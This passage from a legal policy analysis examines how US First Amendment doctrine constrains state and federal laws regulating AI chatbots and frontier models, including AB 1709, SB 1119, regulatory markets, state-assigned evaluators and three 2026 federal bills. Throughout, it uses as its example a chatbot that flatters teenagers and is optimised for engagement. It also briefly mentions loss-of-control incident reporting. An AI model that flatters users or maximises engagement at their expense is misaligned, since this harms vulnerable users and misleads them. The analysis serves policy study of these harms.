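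If chatbot output is speech, *Lakewood* is a serious obstacle to any law that requires an official to approve each model before release by deciding whether it is "safe" or "in the public interest". The legislature would need to set criteria definite enough for a judge to review a refusal. The attorney general's power under AB 1709 to add features is less vulnerable to this challenge, because a regulation applies to every platform and the attorney general must publish a draft and give reasons. The power to extend the law to other kinds of service, or to exempt some, looks more like the mayor's in *Lakewood*, because an attorney general could use it to reward friendly companies. However, AB 1709 requires a finding before any extension, which the mayor did not have to make.

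An official who changes a definition must also give notice before enforcing it. The Federal Communications Commission used to treat a single swear word on live television as too brief to punish, then changed its policy and applied the new one to earlier broadcasts. The Supreme Court set aside the commission's decisions in 2012 because the networks had lacked fair notice. A state official could adopt a stricter definition of flattery in March, but could not use it to punish a company for replies its chatbot gave in January.

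Officials can also suppress speech without issuing a rule. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to warn the public about books unsuitable for people under 18. The commission could not ban anything, but it wrote to distributors, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it sent its lists to the police. An officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that the commission's practices were unconstitutional censorship.

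The Court unanimously reaffirmed the principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo had run New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's office for frontier AI. The NRA alleged that she told an insurer she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held that an official may criticise speech but may not use the threat of enforcement to make someone else suppress it. Lower courts consider the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

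The letter in which 42 attorneys general called sycophantic chatbot replies "dark patterns" has some of these features. The attorneys general can sue the recipients, and like the Rhode Island commission, they wanted to protect young people from words. But *Bantam Books* did not bar officials from genuinely trying to help a company comply with a valid law, and the letter tied its warning to existing consumer protection law. The letter would be unlawful coercion mainly if the replies were protected speech and the states had no realistic legal claim against them.

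Missouri's demand for records over how chatbots ranked presidents is much more vulnerable, because the speech is political and the legal violation is hard to identify. In a close precedent, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton used his state's consumer protection law to demand records from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements beside extremist posts on X. In May 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking the demand as probable retaliation. An AI company could seek a similar order, though it would still have to pay its lawyers and might prefer not to anger the official.

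### The lawsuits against AB 1709

Google, Meta and TikTok each sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on November 4, 2026, to stop him from enforcing AB 1709 against them. Google and Meta filed in federal court in the Northern District of California, and TikTok filed in the Central District, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026).

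*Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026) lists Meta's five claims. In two of them, Meta argues that the bans on personalised feeds and autoplay violate the First Amendment. In the other three, it argues that Section 230 overrides both bans and the requirement to delete an under-16 user's account if it can't be offered without the banned features. Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that generally prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Meta did not challenge the rule that platforms must check users' ages before offering those features to anyone.

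None of Meta's five claims challenges the attorney general's power to add features. Bot Mutiny reports that Meta's complaint mentions the power and notes that the attorney general had not yet used it. Meta may not have challenged it because a company normally has to show that a law injures it, which is difficult when the attorney general has issued no regulation under that power. Winning on the two named features would also give Meta strong arguments against any similar addition. The lawsuits therefore test the legislature's definition and may leave the delegation to the attorney general untouched.

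The speech claim is stronger for feeds than for autoplay, because a feed at least involves choosing what to show, while autoplay only starts the next video without a tap. Google seems to recognise the difference, since The Dispute Index summarises its First Amendment claim as covering only the feeds.

Meta also argues that the law covers every child under 16, regardless of how little time they spend online or what their parents want. It proposes instead a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. Rijo points out that many of the protections Meta describes come from its August settlement with the states, including California. That doesn't defeat Meta's argument, because a judge may ask why the state needed a complete ban in January if it accepted a parental override as adequate protection in August. Lecher reports that Google also told the court the law would frustrate its efforts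 to give younger users "safe, responsible, and enriching experiences".

*Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*, from the privacy group EPIC, describes the lawsuits as mostly a repeat of arguments Davila rejected in August. That is largely true of the arguments about feeds, but another judge doesn't have to follow Davila, and AB 1709 is stricter than SB 976 because a parent can't consent to a feed. That difference matters only if the feeds are speech. If Davila was right, a court would not review the breadth of the ban, which Meta complains about, under the First Amendment.

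Legislators had already dropped a stricter version of the law that would have been harder to defend in court. EPIC's *Letter of Support if Amended AB 1709* (2026) warned that banning children from having accounts raised "serious First Amendment problems", because it kept them from reading and speaking in some of the main places where people debate. No judge had ruled on the three challenges by November 13, seven weeks before the law was due to take effect, and Bonta had not responded in court.

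Section 230 would probably be less useful to a chatbot company. It covers information that somebody else provides, but a model writes its own replies. If the company denied that its model had written the replies, it would also weaken its claim that they were the company's speech.

### Lists that legislators write

A legislature avoids the problem in *Lakewood* by deciding what to forbid, but the more precisely it names harmful words, the more clearly its law is content-based. California lost one AI law this way, a 2024 ban on certain deceptive deepfakes of candidates near an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down the following year because the state could have fought false speech with less restrictive measures, such as correcting it. Kohls was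 a human speaker using AI as a tool, so his case did not depend on whether a model can speak.

The two chatbot laws are lists of separate rules, and a judge could strike down some and keep others. The table assumes the chatbots' replies are speech.

| Rule for users under 18 | Content-based? | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour default limit on sessions (California) | No | Fairly good |
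| No encouragement of self-harm (California) | Yes | Fairly good, since the danger is grave and the rule narrow |
| No simulated romantic interest (California) | Yes | Uncertain |
| No disproportionate praise (California) | Yes | Uncertain, and depends on proof of harm |
| No "personal opinions" (New York) | Yes | Poor |

The session limit could still be struck down. In 2024 Davila blocked the parts of SB 976 that by default kept children from receiving notifications at certain hours. A Massachusetts precedent supports restrictions on encouraging self-harm. The state convicted Michelle Carter of manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, partly by phone, to go through with his suicide, and in 2019 its highest court rejected her free-speech defence.

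New York's ban on opinions is the hardest to defend because it covers so much valuable speech. A general-purpose chatbot could not tell a 17-year-old who will vote next year which side had the better argument in a debate. She might find opinions elsewhere, but the state would have to explain how hearing one from a chatbot endangers her. New York could narrow the rule to opinions about the user herself, which is closer to the emotional manipulation that worried legislators.

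### Damages as state action

The First Amendment limits how courts define harm, even in private lawsuits. In 1960 the *New York Times* ran an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement that contained several small errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued the newspaper for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a state uses its power over speech when its courts enforce such a judgment, just as when it passes a statute. To win a libel suit, public officials have since had to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

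Courts protect the publishers of bad advice out of a similar concern. Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat became so ill that they needed liver transplants. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected their suit against the publisher, holding that product liability law covers physical things rather than ideas and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. If a chatbot gave similarly dangerous advice, its developer would cite this case.

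Families therefore have good reason to sue over a chatbot's design rather than its ideas. A claim that the company let a 13-year-old talk all night, or never checked her age, doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her. Conway relied on that distinction in *Garcia* when she treated the app as a product. Flattery is harder to classify as design or ideas. The family would call it a setting because the company can reduce it across all conversations. The company would say that nobody can measure flattery without reading what the chatbot wrote.

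A court that treated the chatbot's replies as speech could still let the family's case proceed. It could require the family to prove more than ordinary carelessness, as *Sullivan* did for libel, by showing that the company knew its chatbot was hurting users. Evidence like the flagged messages that the Raine family describes could meet that stricter test.

### A developer's own rules

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies that run forums for speech. The Supreme Court confirmed this in a 2019 case about a non-profit that operated public-access television channels in Manhattan. A developer can therefore forbid its chatbot to discuss elections, praise essays or express opinions, whatever its reasons, without violating users' constitutional rights. After *Moody*, the First Amendment may also protect the developer's choices. A state that ordered a company to make its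 chatbot more conservative would face the same objection Florida faced when it required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised.

The First Amendment gives developers more freedom to define harm than the other three deciders, but a legislature can't simply require developers to define it on the state's behalf. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's privacy, required online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it compelled businesses to give opinions on a disputed subject and made them "censors for the State".

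SB 1119's risk assessments resemble that requirement, since an operator must evaluate whether its chatbot could cause severe emotional harm and then mitigate the risks it finds. The state would answer that the earlier law was about other people's posts and articles, while SB 1119 makes a company test its own product, as a toymaker does. That argument should work for a hazard such as a chatbot encouraging a child to starve herself. It is weaker if the supposed hazard is an idea, and weaker still if courts decide that a chatbot's replies are the developer's speech.

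### Advertising, warnings and disclosure

States have more room to regulate through consumer protection law because it mostly deals with what companies tell their customers. The First Amendment protects commercial speech, such as advertising, less than political or artistic speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a state can ban misleading advertisements. It can restrict truthful ones if the restriction directly advances a substantial state interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. If the flattering chatbot's maker advertised it as "safe for teens" while its own data showed 5,000 injured users, an attorney general could sue over the false claim without deciding whether the chatbot's replies are speech.

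The same reasoning explains why it is risky to call a chatbot's answers deceptive. A ranking of presidents is opinion on a political subject and doesn't offer anything for sale. A company doesn't lose protection by charging for such opinion, any more than a newspaper does. If a chatbot recommended a sponsor's headphones but was presented as an independent adviser, the recommendation would be much closer to advertising, and the state could treat it as advertising. The FTC's proposed policy on the "suppression of accuracy" covers both kinds of case, so its lawfulness would depend heavily on which products the agency pursued.

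States can also require companies to disclose facts. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under that ruling, a state can make a company disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A notice that a user is talking to AI almost certainly qualifies. A notice that "flattery from chatbots damages your friendships" might not, because the science is disputed and the company would have to argue against its own product.

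The trade group NetChoice has asked a federal court to block California's mental health warning labels for social media, arguing that they force companies to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Courts have long accepted warnings on cigarettes, but when they first did, few people outside the industry disputed that smoking kills. Good evidence of harm therefore helps an official justify both a restriction and a warning.

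A law that only requires disclosure can still violate the First Amendment. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, harassment and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. The court found that it went beyond facts about a product by making companies reveal their opinions on divisive political subjects, and that it was not narrowly tailored to the state's purpose. California later agreed not to enforce it.

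The case suggests that courts may block laws that make developers publish their own definitions of harm. SB 53 probably can require a company to describe how it tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon, because that description is mostly factual and nobody defends such weapons. A law that made developers publish how their chatbots define "bias" or "misinformation" would be much more like the one California failed to defend. Legislators could reduce the risk by asking for measurements, such as how often a chatbot changes a correct answer when a teenager objects to it.

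## Dividing the task among several deciders

A legislature can let one body propose a definition of harm, a second approve it and a third review it. The case for this is that the four deciders have different weaknesses, so one can correct another's mistakes. California's AB 1709, for example, already divides the task between legislators and the attorney general. But each extra step takes time and gives opponents another chance to stop a definition. Voters may also struggle to tell whom to blame when a harm is left out of the definition.

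### A list with an expiry date

In the simplest design, legislators write a list of forbidden behaviours and let an official add others that meet a test in the statute. Each addition expires after a fixed period unless legislators confirm it, and a judge can review it in the meantime.

American drug law has worked in a similar way since 1984. Chemists kept selling slightly altered versions of banned drugs, much as a chatbot company might replace flattery with a streak counter. Congress therefore let the US attorney general ban a new drug temporarily when this is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The temporary ban now lasts two years and can be extended for a third, but the attorney general can make it permanent through a longer procedure, without a vote in Congress. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the power to impose temporary bans in *Touby v. United States*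 (1991).

Colorado gives its legislators a bigger role. New state agency regulations there generally expire the following year unless legislators pass a bill to keep them. This kind of clause also avoids a constitutional problem, because legislators confirm an addition by passing a statute. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a single chamber of Congress cancel an official's decision, because Congress has to pass a statute to change the law.

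Good rules can lapse because legislators are busy or quarrelling. In 2019 Idaho's two chambers adjourned without passing the bill that renewed the state's regulations. More than 8,000 pages of rules were due to expire at once, and the governor had to reissue most of them temporarily.

Whether an expiry clause is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. Suppose an attorney general adds 20 features to a list over several years, 16 of them sound and four mistaken. Legislators let three of the mistakes lapse, but they also fail to confirm four of the sound additions. If a missing rule does as much damage as a mistaken one, the clause has made the list slightly worse. It improves the list only if legislators neglect fewer than three sound additions, or if mistaken rules do more damage than missing ones.

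### The flattering chatbot, from complaint to court

Suppose a state law on chatbots lists several forbidden behaviours but not flattery. The attorney general may add a behaviour to the list if the evidence shows that it harms children's health, the harm outweighs the benefits to users, and no narrower rule would have a better balance of benefits and costs. Each addition lasts two years. The timetable below assumes that the regulation takes 287 days from draft to final version, the FTC's average under the ordinary procedure.

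| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Parents | Fifty families complain about lost sleep and falling grades |
| February to May 2027 | Attorney general | Demands records from the company and a rival, and compares similar teenagers |
| June 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Publishes a draft regulation and the evidence for it |
| March 14, 2028 | Attorney general | Issues the final regulation, with answers to the public's comments |
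| May 2028 | Company | Has to comply, and asks a court to block the regulation |
| May 2030 | Legislature | The addition lapses unless legislators have confirmed it |

The attorney general's main choice before the June draft is between a complete ban on the feature and a cheaper rule that stops the flattery after an hour of conversation. The ban would prevent $2 million more harm than the hour rule but cost $5 million more. Under the statute's test, the attorney general should therefore propose the hour rule, even though the ban's benefits would also exceed its costs.

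The company might comment that parents can already delete the app, while a children's group might ask for the complete ban. The attorney general would have to answer both, and a judge could later read those answers. An independent panel could publish its opinion of the evidence before the attorney general decides. That would make it harder for the attorney general to add a feature for political reasons, though the panel would need its own staff to do more than repeat what the two sides told it.

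In court, the company could argue that the evidence was too weak or that the regulation went beyond the statute. Because legislators expressly gave the attorney general this power, the judge would probably accept a reasonable finding on the evidence. The judge would decide the First Amendment question independently, and the company could still challenge the hour rule as content-based. A lawsuit could also use up the short time before the addition expires. If the judge suspended the regulation for a year, only one year would remain when it took effect again, so the statute should not count time under suspension.

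By 2030 legislators would have better evidence than the attorney general had in 2028, because researchers could check whether teenagers slept more after the change. But the company would need only one committee chair to hold up the confirming bill, instead of having to persuade a majority that flattery is harmless. The two chambers could reduce this risk with a rule guaranteeing every addition a recorded vote.

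The process would take about 16 months from the first complaint to a binding regulation. That is quick for a regulation but a long wait for the teenagers, so the attorney general would still want the power to sue under existing consumer law in the meantime.

### Regulatory markets

A government could also choose the result it wants and let private organisations work out how to achieve it. Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose this in *Regulatory Markets* because legislators, officials and judges often understand AI too poorly to write detailed requirements, while industry bodies that understand it have no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

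Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome. These regulators compete for the business of AI companies, each of which must hire one. A private regulator can write rules, inspect companies and penalise violations, and Hadfield and Clark also expect it to build new tools, such as software that constantly samples a bank's transactions. At the time, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic, both companies that such a system would regulate.

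For the flattering chatbot, a legislature might decide that no more than one teenage user in 1,000 should suffer harm from lost sleep. The current rate of harm is one in 200. One private regulator might make the company remove the flattery, which would prevent 80% of the harm and just meet the target if all the harm came from lost sleep. Another might get the same result by ending conversations at 10 p.m. The legislature would make the value judgement, and the company could choose the cheaper method.

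Companies might choose the most lenient private regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The state can take away a lenient regulator's licence only if it notices the leniency. Suppose a private regulator's licence is worth $10 million, and the regulator can earn an extra $1 million by approving the flattery feature without checking properly. It has a financial reason to be strict only if its chance of losing the licence is above 10%. To catch careless approvals that often, the state would have to measure teenagers' sleep itself or pay somebody else to, which requires some of the expertise that the private regulators were supposed to supply.

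Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach will not suit every case. It seems to work best for common, measurable harms, because an official can compare the results of several private regulators. It is much weaker for a disaster that has never happened. Two private regulators might both report zero deaths from biological weapons for ten years, even if one had allowed a far more dangerous model.

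California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have put the attorney general in charge of such a market. Private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations would have submitted plans for keeping the risks of AI products acceptably low to the attorney general, who would have approved the plans and could have withdrawn approval from a body that failed to follow its plan. In the version McNerney introduced, a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

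Private plans would thus have supplied much of the definition of harm, and the attorney general would have judged whether they were good enough. That is a better safeguard than the Illinois liability shield, under which no official had to approve a developer's protocol. But the defence would have given developers another reason to look for a lenient certifier. If a private body had approved a chatbot by mistake, a family could have been denied damages because of that approval rather than a jury's judgement. The bill did not become law in 2025, but a federal bill took up its central idea in 2026.

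### State-assigned testers

A state can choose the tester so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would require chatbots likely to be used by children to pass a test before release. Legislators would name five categories of harm: mental health, physical harm, misuse of children's data, design unsuited to a child's age, and financial exploitation. A state agency would write the standards for each category through rulemaking and review them at least once a year.

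The agency would keep a list of at least five independent evaluators and assign one to each company. The company would pay into a state fund instead of paying the evaluator directly, and no evaluator could test the same company for more than two cycles in a row. Evaluators would have to simulate long conversations with children of different ages. These tests would suit the flattering chatbot, whose harm builds up over weeks. The reports would be public, unlike the full audits under SB 1119.

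A 2013 study by Esther Duflo and colleagues provides good evidence for this way of choosing evaluators. It covered pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. In the experiment, some factories got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories polluted less. Because the experiment made several changes at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Smoke is also much easier to measure than emotional dependency, one of the harms in the model bill.

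The bill's biggest practical problem is that it requires a new evaluation after any substantive change, including to the model's weights or safety filters. If 100 companion apps each changed once a month, five evaluators would have to do 1,200 evaluations a year, or 240 each. The requirement could also delay fixes. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days, but a company covered by this bill might first have to ask whether restoring the older model needed a new evaluation. An exception for returning to a version that had already passed would solve this.

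The timetable is also flawed, because some evaluators could have to test a chatbot before they knew what standards it had to meet. The agency would have 180 days from the law's effective date to write its standards, but companies would have to submit existing chatbots for evaluation within three months. New chatbots could not launch until the standards existed.

Besides the tests, the bill would prohibit companies from optimising a chatbot for children's agreement, engagement or session length. This would cover the flattering chatbot if its developer had trained it on whatever kept teenagers talking. The attorney general and injured families could both sue. A company would also be liable for any actual injury its chatbot caused, even if it had taken all reasonable care, so a certificate would not protect it as it would have under SB 813. Families could therefore still go to court if their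 children suffered a harm that the agency had missed. But if a chatbot's replies are speech, mandatory approval before release would also invite a challenge under *Lakewood*.

### Three federal bills

Members of Congress made three major proposals in 2026 to regulate the most capable AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan later revised it without Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, written by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

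| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is too dangerous | Congress defines catastrophe, and developers set their own capability thresholds | Federal regulator, when it decides whether to approve a model | Federal government, through binding safety standards |
| Who tests models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
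| When the government can stop a model | When it presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Before release, by refusing approval | Before release, or by emergency order |
| Stronger state laws | Survive under the revised bill | Survive | Survive |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the task among the most deciders. Congress defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California did in SB 53, with the same numerical thresholds. A new under secretary of commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Each large developer chooses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The secretary of commerce can suspend a model's development or use after finding in writing that the risk is imminent.

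The bill would correct one weakness in SB 53. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody had died or been injured. This rule would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

Its test for adequate precautions is less reassuring. A verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1-in-100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass. It could pass even if a $200 million safeguard would have removed the risk entirely, because the definition, unlike the Hand formula, doesn't require the verifier to consider whether a cheap extra precaution is available.

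Developers would choose their verifier, so the FRONTIER Act has the same leniency problem as other regulatory markets. As safeguards, verifiers must be independent of the AI industry, the under secretary can order extra assessments to check their work, and a verifier loses its licence if it failed to identify inadequate precautions in models it approved. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier therefore mainly risks losing its licence, which may happen too late to prevent a catastrophe.

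Another flaw is that the under secretary can raise the threshold of 10^26 computing operations that determines which models the law covers, but cannot lower it. Under the bill, the under secretary must consider improvements in efficiency, yet those improvements are mostly reasons to lower the threshold, which would take another statute.

The MONITOR Act would give the government more control because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach law. Like the state model bill, the Act could face a *Lakewood* challenge. It would also rely on private verifiers, so the regulator could base its decisions on evidence from organisations it doesn't run.

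The SAFE AI Act draft gives officials the most power. The government would set the safety standards, and its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require developers to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The government could thus treat very rapid progress as a danger in itself, before any particular model had shown a harmful ability. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

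Government testing is more practical for these models than for companion chatbots, because far fewer developers make them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in which the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed federal framework, counted roughly five frontier labs and suggested that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private market. It also warned that a mandatory test has little force if a developer may release its model when the government misses a deadline. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would still need enough skilled evaluators to keep up with every release. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

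Congress has passed none of the three. Its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

### Whether state definitions survive

The federal proposals changed most in how far they would override state law. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* points out that the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 could have lost its force, while laws on companion chatbots would have remained. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to three functions, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Its sponsors wanted a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting "to prevent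 a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

By December none of the three proposals would have overridden stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Leaving stronger state laws in place could burden developers, who might have to satisfy one definition in California and another in New York, although those two states' definitions of catastrophic risk are already almost identical. But it would also let a state respond to a danger that federal officials had missed or chosen to ignore.

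A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, from states, American Samoa and the District of Columbia, had asked Congress for this in September. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists their five requests:

- federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts in model safety
- a government-led response to AI incidents, with public findings
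- experienced people making critical safety decisions without pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no override of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones

The attorneys general wanted federal experts to define the dangers of advanced models and set the standards, rather than define them themselves, but they wanted to keep the power to enforce those standards. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to their first request. A coalition that included Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports made a similar request a week before the attorneys general did, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory standards. Even the revised FRONTIER Act would not do this.

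The last request also protects the attorneys general's own role, but there is a good reason for it. If only federal officials can enforce a definition, a president who dislikes it can make it ineffective by telling them not to sue. Under the July FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could receive incident reports and seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to pause until the federal one ended. The bill gave the states less than the full authority they wanted, because a weak federal lawsuit could delay a stronger state one.
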